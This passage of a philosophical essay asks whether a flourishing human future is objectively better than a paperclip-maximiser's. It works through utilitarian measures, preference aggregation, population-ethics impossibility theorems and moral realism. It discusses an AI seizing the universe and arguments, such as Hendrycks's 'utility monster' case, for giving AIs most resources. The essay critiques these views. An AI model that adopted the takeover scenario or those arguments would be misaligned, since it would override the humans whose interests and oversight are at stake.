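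The theories' scores for P differ most if Clippy isn't conscious. A hedonist must then score P at zero. A perfectionist who values achievement whether or not anyone experiences it could give P a high score, and so could a desire theorist who thinks that an unfeeling system has desires that count. "Total wellbeing" therefore refers to a family of measures, and anyone using one must first choose which.

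If we choose pleasure as the measure, F does not rank first either. The best future is one in which all available matter has become hedonium, meaning whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. Carlsmith compares this with the paperclip future and finds the two uncomfortably alike. In both, a powerful agent fills the universe with its favourite pattern, and existing humans are an inefficient use of atoms. Carlsmith adds that replacing pleasure with something grander does not change this point.

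The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this the centre of an attack on total utilitarianism in a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He asks what the measure implies if AIs turn out to be sentient, can feel more pleasure than we can, and need less energy to do so. Such AIs would be real examples of the "utility monster", an imaginary creature from an old objection to utilitarianism. It turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that giving it everything maximises the total. Hendrycks discusses a compromise he takes from Shulman and Bostrom's proposal for sharing the world with such beings, in which AIs receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the rest. He thinks even this shows a utilitarian's priorities, since a utilitarian who could not both guarantee human survival and achieve a nearly maximal total would be tempted to risk our survival. He cites an estimate by the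 Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that about half as many accept it because AI will be fitter to survive.

The argument is that total wellbeing must be the wrong measure because it ranks a universe of blissful machines above one with human beings in it, and that ranking is appalling. Utilitarians can answer that people have often been appalled by impartial conclusions that were correct. Slave owners, for example, objected to the claim that everyone's welfare counts equally. Utilitarians can also point out that their measure gives them strong reasons to stop Clippy, since a machine that cares only about paperclips would not produce bliss except by accident, and that nobody yet knows whether AIs would have good lives, bad lives or no experiences at all. This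 uncertainty is a good reply to the charge that utilitarians should want to hand over the world today, but it doesn't change the ranking of the two futures if we stipulate that the machines are blissful.

Hendrycks's alternative matters more for P1. Under "Eigenism", each individual gives weight to another's wellbeing in proportion to how closely the two are connected, so a parent may care more for a child than for a stranger. One obvious worry is that people often feel closest to those of their own sex or race. Even if Eigenism can deal with that, its ranking is not neutral between valuers, because a Clippy that followed the same rule would favour the minds most closely connected to Clippy. Someone who rejects total wellbeing in favour of Eigenism therefore gives up a candidate for the neutral measure without replacing it.

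Total pleasure is also hard to measure neutrally even among humans, because subtracting suffering from pleasure requires an exchange rate between them. Classical utilitarians think that enough happy afternoons can make up for an hour of agony, while negative utilitarians think that no number can. A complete description of both experiences would not obviously settle who is right. Some realists reply that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good, but Clippy, if it feels anything, may learn this and still care only about paperclips.

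### Adding up everyone's preferences

A more modest proposal, preference utilitarianism, is to add up how much each agent prefers each future and pick the future with the highest total. This avoids declaring that pleasure or intelligence is the true standard. Carlsmith describes its appeal for people who don't want to impose their own contingent will on the world. By acting on a compromise between everyone's wills, they seem to regain the objective basis that antirealism took away.

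To add preferences together we need numbers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get them from choices between gambles. They assumed that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that they satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still does so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. When all four conditions hold, there is a utility function, *u*, that assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

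Suppose the possible futures are F, P and S, a split in which humans and Clippy each get half of the reachable universe. Humans, treated for simplicity as one agent, have a utility of 1 for F and 0 for P. If they are indifferent between S and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of F and a 40 per cent chance of P, their utility for S is 0.6. Clippy has a utility of 0 for F and 1 for P. Its utility for S is 0.5, because it is indifferent between half the universe for certain and an even chance of all or nothing. The summed utilities are 1 for F, 1 for P and 1.1 for S, so the split ranks highest, which looks like a sensible compromise.

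However, the numbers 0 and 1 were only a convenient choice. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The expected value of the new function is *a* times the old expected value plus *b*, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means it has no natural zero or unit. We can therefore multiply all of Clippy's utilities by 3 without changing what Clippy prefers or how strong its preferences are relative to one another.

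| Clippy's utilities multiplied by | Total for F | Total for P | Total for S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | F |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | S |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | P |

The flourishing future (F) ranks first if the multiplier is below 0.8, S if it is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the paperclip future (P) if it is above 1.2. Every row of the table describes the same two agents with the same preferences, so the preferences alone do not determine which future ranks first.

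John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that people sometimes cite in favour of adding utilities. If individuals and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This is a strong reason to use a sum, but Harsanyi's conditions don't fix the weights, and the results in the table depend entirely on the weights.

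Several proposals would fix them. The simplest is to give each agent's worst option 0 and its best option 1, as the example did. The result then depends on which options are on the list, though the rule seems fair because it gives everyone the same range. If we add a fourth future, Q, which has twice as many paperclips as P and which humans think is exactly as bad as P, Clippy's utilities become 0 for F, 0.25 for S, 0.5 for P and 1 for Q. F then scores 1 and S only 0.85, so F now ranks above S, although neither humans nor Clippy have changed their minds about F and S. To apply the rule to whole futures, we would have to decide whether the list includes futures that are physically out of reach, and we can't settle that from the agents' preferences.

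Another proposal gives every agent's utilities the same variance, rather than the same distance between the extremes. In the original example, S still scores highest, at about 2.68, but P (2.45) now comes slightly ahead of F (2.43), whereas the two tied under the first rule. They differ only because humans put S a little away from the middle of their scale, while Clippy puts it exactly in the middle. This method also requires deciding how much each option counts towards the variance, which can matter when we list two nearly identical futures separately.

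If the true unit were some physical sign of how intensely an agent wants something, such as the strength of a feeling, an unfeeling Clippy would count for nothing, and the measure would again be based on experience. Many people would accept equal weight for every agent as a matter of fairness, but fairness is a moral principle that Clippy has no reason to share. Equal weight also requires a way of counting agents. Clippy could make a million copies of itself, and if every copy gets an equal say, the effect is the same as multiplying its utilities by a million.

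We could use only the order in which each agent ranks the futures, without comparing how strong different agents' preferences are. Humans rank them F, S, P and Clippy ranks them P, S, F. They disagree about every pair, so the rule that we should prefer whatever everyone prefers doesn't rank any of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no general method of turning individual orderings into a collective one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single individual dictates the result. Agents who disagree may still bargain and settle on S, but the outcome depends on what each could get without a bargain, so it doesn't show which future is better.

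Carlsmith thinks that pure preference utilitarianism also fails for other reasons, and cites possible people, paperclippers and sadists as problem cases. If every new satisfied preference makes a future better, we should fill the universe with minds that want only what is already there. And if a sadist's preferences count like anyone else's, enough sadists could justify torturing someone. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that other agents' preferences have no weight. A nice person treats the fact that aliens don't want to die as a reason not to kill them, even if their values are strange. But this describes what nice people value, and a paperclipper like Clippy doesn't share those values.

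### An impossibility theorem

Suppose that someone solved all of this, so that we knew exactly how well off everyone in a future would be, on a single scale. We would still need a rule for ranking futures with different numbers of people in them, and the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that every possible rule has consequences most people find very hard to accept. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest of them. No transitive ranking of populations satisfies these four conditions, other things being equal:

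- **Quality.** There is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population in which everyone has very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any three welfare levels, high, middle and low, and any population at the high level. Then there is a larger population at the low level such that moving everyone in both groups to the middle level would give a result at least as good.
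- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** A population does not become worse if everyone in it becomes better off and further people with positive welfare join them.

The proof starts with a population K of the kind that Quality guarantees, say a thousand people at welfare level 100. Let levels 1, 2 and 3 all count as very low. Let M be the population formed by raising everyone in K to level 101 and adding enough people at level 1, say a million, for Inequality Aversion to apply. Then L, in which all 1,001,000 people are at level 2, is at least as good as M. By Egalitarian Dominance, T, in which the same number of people are at level 3, is better than L. But everyone in T has very low welfare, so by Quality K is at least as good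 as T. Therefore K is better than M. This contradicts Dominance Addition, which implies that M is not worse than K because everyone in K is better off in M and the million added lives are worth living.

Total utilitarians avoid this result by rejecting Quality. They accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proves a theorem with five weaker conditions, one of which replaces Quality. It requires only that in some case adding a group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some people in terrible suffering together with any number of people with lives barely worth living. Total utilitarians must reject this too, because on their view enough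 lives barely worth living outweigh any amount of suffering. Arrhenius notes that the result holds even if we have all the information about people's welfare that we could wish for, so solving the scaling problem would not avoid it.

Leaving one gap in the ranking is not enough to avoid the contradiction. Suppose we say that K and T are not comparable. T is better than L, and L is at least as good as M, so if M is at least as good as K, then T is better than K after all. Eckersley, who was looking for safer goals for AI systems, shows that we must give up at least two of the comparisons in any cycle of this kind. We could also deny that "better than" is transitive, but Arrhenius argues in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that such theorems can be proved without assuming it. When the conditions are about what people ought to choose instead of what is better, the contradiction becomes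 a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

These theorems create a difficulty for moral realists as well as for people who want to construct a measure. A realist thinks that there is a true ranking of populations, and facts cannot contradict each other, so at least one of the conditions must be false, however obvious it seems. The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers this kind of problem a greater challenge to realism than the usual metaphysical objections. Shelly Kagan has suggested that the problem is easier for someone who thinks of morality as a tool that people made for their own purposes, because a useful tool might be inconsistent. Cowie (2022), in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, argues that if the conditions are part of what "better" means, then the concept is incoherent, like that of a round square, and nothing is better than anything else.

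Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, replies that the conditions are not nearly certain enough for this. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 were inconsistent, we would have no idea what had gone wrong and might well stop trusting arithmetic. Nobody would be that bewildered if Quality turned out to be false. Total utilitarians already reject it, and in 2021, 29 researchers jointly declared that an adequate theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The conditions also cover every possible population, so one of them could fail only in extreme cases and still be nearly true, as Newton's mechanics was. Moberger also points out that free will, personal identity and many other topics involve sets of plausible claims that can't all be true, yet most philosophers have not decided that there are no facts about these topics.

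This seems right about the existence of an objective ranking. Total utilitarianism is a consistent ranking, and a realist can hold that it or some rival is the true one. But the theorems make it harder to argue for such a claim in the usual way, by showing that a ranking agrees with our firmest judgements, because no ranking agrees with all of them. They raise the same difficulty for an antirealist who wants a consistent ranking of futures by the standards of people who hold all those judgements. Knutsson, by contrast, denies that the subject is so intractable. Many of the conditions appeal only to those who think one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and Knutsson thinks this assumption explains much of the disagreement about which theories are satisfactory.

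None of the theorems makes it hard to rank F above P. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers whether all the rival theories might favour the same policy, given the facts about the climate, and something similar may be true of paperclips. If nobody in P is conscious and life in F is good, a total utilitarian will prefer F. So will an average utilitarian who scores a future without people at zero, and so will most people who reject both theories. A negative utilitarian will not prefer F if it contains any suffering. The others begin to disagree if Clippy's machinery can feel, or when they have to decide how large a risk of E is worth taking for a better chance of F.

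## Moral realism: the claim that a paperclip future is worse in fact

Moral realists deny P1. They think some futures are better than others whether or not anyone has found a formula for how much better, just as one rock was heavier than another before anybody made scales. So they don't have to build a measure out of entropy, pleasure or votes and then persuade everyone to adopt it.

In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 62 per cent of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the question on moral realism accepted or leaned towards it and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. At comparable departments, support for realism rose from 56 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2020. The question did not define its terms, so the majority may include people who are realists only in the weak sense that they think some moral claims are true.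 A more detailed question drew 1,024 answers: 32 per cent for naturalist realism, 27 per cent for non-naturalism, 21 per cent for constructivism, 11 per cent for expressivism (a form of noncognitivism) and 5 per cent for error theory. Some people chose more than one.

The balance can be different outside philosophy departments. *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* reports that two friends polled about 50 people at a conference for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. They defined moral realism as belief in stance-independent moral facts for anyone who didn't know the term. Anti-realists outnumbered realists by about two to one.

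Realists disagree about what kind of fact would make P, the paperclip future, worse than F, the flourishing one. Non-naturalists think no science studies facts of this kind. Naturalists compare them with facts about health, and hedonic realists think we experience them directly in pleasure and pain.

### Reasons and deliberation

Non-naturalists think that facts about what is good, or about what someone has reason to do, can't be reduced to the facts of physics or psychology. They disagree about how much this adds to our picture of the world. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think it adds very little, and *Anything but Quiet* (Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh 2021) discusses their position under the labels "quietist" and "relaxed" realism. Scanlon draws a comparison with arithmetic. Mathematicians settle whether there is a prime number between 10 and 12 by doing mathematics, without having to locate the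 number 11 in space. Scanlon thinks we similarly settle whether agony gives someone a reason to avoid it by thinking carefully about reasons, as long as our conclusions don't conflict with science.

This standard may be too permissive. Suppose Clippy develops a subject called the theory of "clip-reasons", in which a fact counts in favour of an action whenever it means the action would produce more paperclips. The theory is consistent and doesn't contradict physics. If that is all a subject needs to contain truths, then there are truths about clip-reasons too, and they favour P.

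David Enoch thinks realists should admit to believing in something extra. According to his Robust Realism, in McPherson and Plunkett's summary, ethical facts are "ungrounded, irreducibly normative, and psychology-independent". His best-known argument for it, in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), starts with the idea that physicists are justified in believing in electrons because their best explanations need them. Enoch asks why needing something for an explanation should justify believing in it, and answers that explaining the world is a project we can't reasonably give up. Deliberating about what to do is another such project, since even someone who wonders whether to stop deliberating has to deliberate about it. And deliberation, Enoch argues, needs normative truths. A woman choosing between two careers is trying to find out which choice makes most sense,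 and she treats the question as having an answer that her decision will not create. This is different from predicting what she will do, or from picking arbitrarily between two tins of soup. Enoch concludes that we are justified in believing in normative truths because they are indispensable to deliberation, just as we are justified in believing in electrons because they are indispensable to explanation.

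If Enoch is right, anyone who seriously asks whether to prevent a paperclip future is committed to the view that there are reasons for or against preventing it. His argument would not show what those reasons are.

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects the analogy that all this depends on. The two cases do seem importantly different. If there are no electrons, explanations that cite them are wrong, but if there are no normative truths, the woman can deliberate exactly as before, provided that she believes in them. It might be just as impossible to deliberate without believing that no earlier cause has fixed our choice, but that would not show that the belief is true. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to improve the argument by replacing deliberation with inquiry, and holds that creatures like us must believe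 in robust normative facts to inquire successfully. But the belief might help an inquirer even if it were false.

It is also unclear whether deliberation needs truths as robust as Enoch's. An antirealist can ask which career she would choose if she knew more, and that question has an answer she could get wrong. Enoch developed his argument in a 2011 book. Faraci's review, *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, notes that the philosopher Hartry Field praised the book on its back cover, ranking it "pretty high" among texts "arguing for an obviously false conclusion".

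The teaching handout *Robust realism* (2026) sets out Enoch's other main argument, which applies to the fight over the empty planet. When two people merely have different preferences, such as playing tennis or seeing a film, each should accept an impartial solution, such as a coin toss, and it is wrong to insist on one's own choice. But if one of them wants to spend the afternoon tormenting a dog, the other doesn't have to accept a coin toss. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not conflicts of mere preference. Someone who feels entitled to refuse Clippy half the planet therefore seems to regard F as more than a matter of taste. An antirealist can answer that the rule about impartial solutions also rests on what we value, and that we value following it when choosing between tennis and a film but not when cruelty is involved. The argument also won't persuade people in this case if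 they think it would be right to give Clippy half the planet.

### Doubts about morality and doubts about evidence

J. L. Mackie, who defended the error theory in 1977, thought that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. They would have to tell people what to do regardless of what those people wanted. Realists often reply with the companions-in-guilt argument, which Terence Cuneo developed at length in *The Normative Web* (2007):

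- If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, that is, facts about what we ought to believe.
- There are epistemic facts.
- So there are moral facts.

The first premise relies on a similarity between moral and epistemic facts, which is that both apply to people regardless of their wishes. A smoker may want to believe that smoking is harmless, but the evidence still gives him reason to believe otherwise. If facts of this kind are too strange to exist, then epistemic facts can't exist either. The second premise is awkward to deny, especially in an argument, since anyone who says that we ought to accept P1 because the case for it is good is appealing to an epistemic fact.

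Some antirealists deny the second premise anyway. They point out that P1 could be true even if there were no reasons to believe anything, because whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether anyone ought to believe it. This position is consistent, but it means they cannot say that a realist ought to change her mind.

Rejecting the first premise seems more promising. Perhaps "you ought to believe that smoking is harmful" means only that the evidence makes it probable, or that believing it is the way to get things right. Clippy needs accurate beliefs about steel and gravity, because it would make fewer paperclips if it ignored evidence. Its own standard therefore gives it a reason to follow evidence, and nothing comparable gives it a reason to care about F. The realist can reply that Clippy ought to follow evidence even about truths that are of no use to it. If Clippy has excellent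 evidence that the number of stars in some unreachable galaxy is even, then surely it ought not to believe that the number is odd. An antirealist would call that belief a mistake by the standard of accurate belief, which Clippy has no need to care about in such a case. So the argument is effective against people who dismiss moral facts *merely* because such facts would apply to everyone regardless of their wishes, but much less effective against someone with a separate account of what evidence is.

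### What experience shows

Hedonic realists think we feel value directly, so we don't have to infer that it exists. Neil Sinhababu starts from moral disagreement, which he thinks is so wide that most of our ways of forming moral beliefs must often lead us into error. He concludes that we should keep only those moral beliefs that come from a process we have independent grounds to trust. Introspection of our present experience is such a process, since it is how we know that lemons taste sour to us. Sinhababu argues that when people introspect on pleasure, they find that it is good, so we can keep this belief after discarding the others. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), traces the concepts of good and bad to such experiences. For her, badness is part of what agony is like, as redness is part of what it is like to see a ripe tomato.

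To call the badness of agony stance-independent is to claim that agony is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, including the person in agony. Someone who held a theory that his own agony was neutral would be mistaken. Agony can be bad in this sense even though it exists only in minds.

The view also distinguishes our case from Clippy's in a principled way. Whenever Clippy saw a length of wire, it might have an overwhelming feeling that the wire was meant to become a paperclip. Through introspection, Clippy would learn about that feeling but nothing about paperclips, just as my delight in a song doesn't show that the song is good when nobody hears it. If Clippy's feeling is a pleasure, the pleasure has value rather than the paperclips.

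The difficulty is the step from what an experience is like to what ought to exist. By introspection I can learn that sugar tastes sweet, but not that there ought to be more sweetness. Perhaps when I attend to a pleasure, I find only that I like it and want it to go on. An antirealist can accept that, because it would be a fact about my attitude. Rawlette would say that this leaves out what is most obvious about agony, and many people who have been in severe pain would agree with her. But even they learned only how their own pain felt. The further claim that a stranger's equal pain makes the universe equally worse seems to come from reflection, and Sinhababu's argument gave us reason to distrust moral beliefs that don't come from introspection.

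### Moral facts as natural facts

Naturalist realists think that moral facts are complicated but ordinary facts about the world. Their best argument is that such facts explain things. Historians might say that a movement against slavery grew partly because slavery had become even worse, and Nicholas Sturgeon argued that we should take such explanations at face value. Peter Railton developed the idea in 1986. In his example, a traveller who feels ill from dehydration longs for milk, but clear liquid would be better for him. He may gradually come to want it as he notices which drinks make him feel better, so a fact about his good helps to explain how his tastes change. Railton's account of moral rightness counts everyone's interests equally. Societies that ignore the interests of some group tend to provoke unrest, and the unrest pushes them, unevenly, towards treating that group better.

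Sturgeon and Richard Boyd belong to a group called the Cornell realists, after the university where several of them worked. Boyd compares goodness with health. Strong lungs, sound sleep and a good appetite tend to occur together and support one another, and no single measurement defines health. Boyd thinks goodness is similarly a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, knowledge and physical safety, along with whatever makes them tend to occur together. On this account, P is clearly worse than a flourishing human future because P contains nothing in the cluster. It is less clear how the account applies to a version of F populated by creatures without human needs.

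The main objection comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who in 1991 imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use the word "good" to praise things and guide their choices, as we do, but a different natural property governs how they apply it. If "good" refers to whichever property governs its use, then we and they are talking about different things and never disagree. Yet most people feel that we would disagree. On the same theory, when Clippy says "P is good", "good" refers to something like abundance in paperclips, and the statement is true.

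Sharon Street made a related objection in a 2006 paper better known for its evolutionary argument against realism. If each community's attitudes determine what its word "good" refers to, she argued, there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" that could make one community's sense of the word the right one. She therefore refused to call such views realist.

### Is realism cheap?

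The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that Street sets the bar for realism too high. In *Good as usual* (2025), he treats values as similar to other features of reality and holds that we can know and describe them in similar ways. He argues for this in detail in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), where he presumes that moral words work like other words unless someone shows otherwise. A sentence such as "Four good nurses helped" combines a number, an evaluation and a description, so a theory of meaning has to handle all three together.

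In the theory Williamson favours, every predicate picks out a property, however artificial, and the property doesn't have to cause anything or interest any scientist. "Better than" therefore picks out a relation between futures, just as "contains more stars than" does. The theory also holds that two predicates pick out the same property if they apply to exactly the same things in every possible world. Suppose that torturing for fun is wrong in every possible world. Since 7 is also prime in every possible world, the fact that torturing for fun is wrong is the same fact as the fact that 7 is prime, described differently. Williamson calls this "strange, but true" and uses it to answer Mackie's worry that moral facts would be peculiar. The two descriptions play very different roles in our thinking, but the fact they describe is no more mysterious than a fact about numbers.

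Williamson also argues that philosopher Jonas Olson's error theory leads to a contradiction. If nothing is haunted, then any given house is not haunted. Likewise, if no act is impermissible, then torture for fun is not impermissible. It is therefore permissible, which is also a moral claim. The argument has less force against someone who doubts that futures can be ranked. That person can say that F is not better than P, that P is not better than F, and that they are not equally good, because no two things stand in any of these relations. But that person must also deny that F is exactly as good as itself.

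Williamson answers Street by comparing "good" with "water". On an imagined planet, the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ rather than H₂O, and people call it "water". When they say that water is XYZ and we say that water is H₂O, both statements are true and we don't disagree. The chemistry of our rivers still doesn't depend on our attitudes. Similarly, we might use "good" for one property while another community uses it for a different one, and each community would state truths that don't depend on what anybody thinks. Williamson grants that such properties might be "parochial", of interest only to those who have a word for them, but he doesn't think this makes the truths about them relative. He also thinks we may be able to reason from parochial values towards more universal ones, as physicists did with their picture of matter.

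If Williamson is right, P1 is false, and it is a stance-independent truth that F is better than P. But it is also a stance-independent truth that P is better for Clippy's purposes than F, and Clippy can use the word "better" in its own language to state that truth. Each side in the fight over the empty planet can then cite a fact, but neither gains anything it can use against the other.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, agrees that this sort of realism is true and considers it easy to establish, but denies that it gives realists what they had hoped for, which was facts that would settle what to do. To show that Williamson's facts don't settle this, Clarke-Doane introduces a second property alongside *ought*, called *ought-twin*. If we ought to stop Clippy, we can define ought-twin so that we ought-twin to let Clippy carry on. We may know both facts and still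 have to decide which one to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

Clarke-Doane considers several replies a realist could make. One is that *ought* marks a deeper division in nature than *ought-twin*. But as the philosopher Matti Eklund observed, if two communities had different words for "tasty" and one word happened to match a chemical element, that would not show that its users had better taste. Another reply is that there are no twin properties, but we would still have to decide whether to be guided by the one set of normative facts that remained. A third is that concluding that I ought to do something just *is* deciding to do it, so the conclusion settles the question. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" a question is one more fact, it has a twin of its own, and if it is a commitment we make,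 then a commitment, not knowledge, has settled the matter, as noncognitivists have always said.

We don't in practice feel torn between ought and ought-twin, and someone who says "I know that I ought, all things considered, to stop Clippy, but shall I?" seems either weak-willed or confused. But a Clippy raised on the twin concepts wouldn't feel torn either, so our lack of hesitation can't show that the facts themselves have settled anything. Clarke-Doane seems right about this, and the point damages P2 as well as realism. According to P2, preferring F is arbitrary because no objective measure supports it. If we would still have to decide whether to follow the objective measure once we knew it, its absence can't be what makes the preference arbitrary. Clarke-Doane also doubts that we *need* normative knowledge to decide. To settle whether to help a drowning child, I need to know that the child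 is drowning and that I can swim, but not that helping would be good.

### Bad futures and empty futures

Ranking F above P does not commit a realist to a view on whether P is *bad*. If we set aside the deaths of people now alive and suppose that Clippy's factories feel nothing, a hedonic realist would value P the same as E, the empty future. P would be terrible only in comparison with what could have happened, just as a cancelled concert is a loss because of the music people miss.

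Other realists can value P and E differently. In 1903, G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. Someone who agrees might put P slightly above E if galaxies of paperclips are beautiful, or slightly below it if they are ugly. Most people have weaker intuitions about unseen beauty than Moore did, and any value they give it will be small compared with the value of the lives in F.

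The difference between a bad future and an empty one could affect what we should do. Suppose that F scores 10 and E scores 0, and that we could install a switch to shut down Clippy's factories after everyone had died. If P also scores 0, using the switch would gain nothing. If P scores −2, using it would gain 2 points, a fifth of the difference between F and E. The warning that a paperclip future would lose almost everything of value can be true even if P isn't bad, since an empty universe would lose just as much.

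Not every realist has to rank F above P, either. A realist who agrees with Kraut and Korsgaard that everything good is good *for someone* may conclude that, leaving aside people now alive, P is not worse, because the people who would have lived in F never exist in P.

The true ranking might also put something else at the top. Hedonic realists measure futures by total pleasure, so they must rank B, a universe turned into hedonium, first. Boyd can rank F first, and so can non-naturalists who think knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. If the hedonic realists are right, a person who fights Clippy to build F is fighting for the wrong future, though F is still better than Clippy's.

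Many people would treat this ranking as evidence against hedonic realism. A non-naturalist can consistently do so by holding that our judgement in favour of F is more secure than any argument for the theory, but this reply isn't open to a follower of Sinhababu, who has already dismissed such judgements as unreliable. Realism is therefore a risky way to defend the future one prefers, because a fact that doesn't depend on our preferences may conflict with them.

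### Authority over Clippy

Suppose the true ranking does put F above P. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith doubts that this would give us authority over Clippy, and his doubt rests on how we respond to cruelty. If some bored men are beating a homeless man in an alley and a passer-by says "Stop", the passer-by isn't giving them information. Carlsmith draws on Stephen Darwall's use of Thomas Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If a man is standing on your foot, you can counsel him that the world would be better by his own standards if he moved. You can also tell him to get off, and you have the authority to do so because it is your foot.

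Being right about what someone should do is different from having authority over them. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who refuses chemotherapy that would help him greatly. Bob is making a serious mistake, but that doesn't obviously entitle anyone to order him into hospital. If futures had an objective ranking, Clippy would be in Bob's position, and others could advise it but the ranking wouldn't entitle them to give it orders.

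In Bob's case, we are right about what is better but have no authority. It seems that people can also have authority when the true ranking is against them. Suppose the planet has inhabitants, and the ranking favours replacing them with the blissful minds of B. When the builders arrive, the inhabitants still seem entitled to tell them to stop. This supports Carlsmith's view that authority must come from something other than a ranking, such as the claims people have over their own bodies and homes.

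However, a realist can believe in more than a ranking of futures. There may be stance-independent facts about what we owe to one another, including the fact that nobody may seize an inhabited planet. Such a fact would give the inhabitants their authority whatever Clippy cared about. Clarke-Doane could reply by defining a twin of obligation that permits the seizure, and Clippy could choose to follow that instead. But a demand can be legitimate even if the other party won't listen, as the passer-by's demand is when the men in the alley laugh at it. So Carlsmith's argument holds against realists who believe only in a true ranking of futures, but not against realism in general. Even a realism that includes obligations gives you little authority on the *empty* planet, where nobody has a prior claim.

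Carlsmith tentatively suggests that authority comes partly from norms that agents with very different values all have reason to uphold, so that each can pursue its ends without destructive conflict. He admits that this doesn't fully capture his reaction to the alley. It doesn't help on the empty planet either, because you and Clippy are equally unwilling to cooperate there.

People trying to prevent a paperclip future may not need authority over Clippy. People build flood walls without claiming authority over the river, and the harm the walls prevent justifies building them. If P is worse than F, that could justify stopping Clippy in much the same way. But if it matters morally that Clippy's desires are frustrated, Clippy differs from a river, and a realist would have to weigh those desires against everything that F contains.

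## Whether we could know an objective ranking

People who build flood walls know that floods do harm. Someone who wants to stop Clippy because the paperclip future is objectively worse also needs to know that it is, and the usual evidence is that it seems worse to almost everyone who thinks about it.

Our preferring F is evidence that F is better only if we would be less likely to prefer F if it were not better. Someone might start out thinking that F and P are equally likely to be the better future. If creatures like us had a 99 per cent chance of preferring F if F is better, but only a 33 per cent chance if P is, then learning that we prefer F should move that person to odds of three to one in favour of F. If the chance is 99 per cent either way, the odds should stay even. Many realists think the true ranking could not have been different, but the test still makes sense. Whether 91 is prime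 could not have been different either, yet a pupil who can't factorise 91 can ask how likely her teacher would be to call it prime if it weren't.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain why our values would match a ranking that doesn't depend on them. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People almost everywhere think they have reason to survive, to put their own children before strangers and to repay help. Chimpanzees seem to have some of the same tendencies. Street claims that we inherit unreflective tendencies that shape our moral judgements, not the judgements themselves. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they had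 to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them.

A realist has to say how this influence relates to the true ranking. One option is that the two are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. If the influence and the true ranking are unrelated, most of our beliefs about value are probably wrong.

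The other option is that selection favoured ancestors who could tell what was really valuable. Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have given us the ability to respond to reasons much as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a better one is that selection favoured feelings that link a situation to a useful response, as the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface does. A mother who feels that her baby's crying demands a response will look after the baby, and more of her children will survive, whether or not the feeling is correct.

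The explanation from fitness needs no facts about value, and it is clear how it works. A predator can eat an animal that fails to notice it, but it is hard to see how missing an irreducible fact about value could harm an animal. It also explains tendencies that many of us think are mistaken. People are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, as we would expect if selection favoured helping relatives and those likely to return the favour. Few realists would say we have this inclination because outsiders really matter less.

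Naturalist realists seem better able to explain how we could know what is good, since selection made us good at noticing some natural facts, such as which foods nourish us. If goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, we may have evolved to notice that too. Street replies that naturalists still have to know *which* natural property goodness is. They must use value judgements to decide that it is the meeting of needs and not an abundance of paperclips, and the reliability of those judgements is already in doubt.

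### Why evolved animals would prefer F anyway

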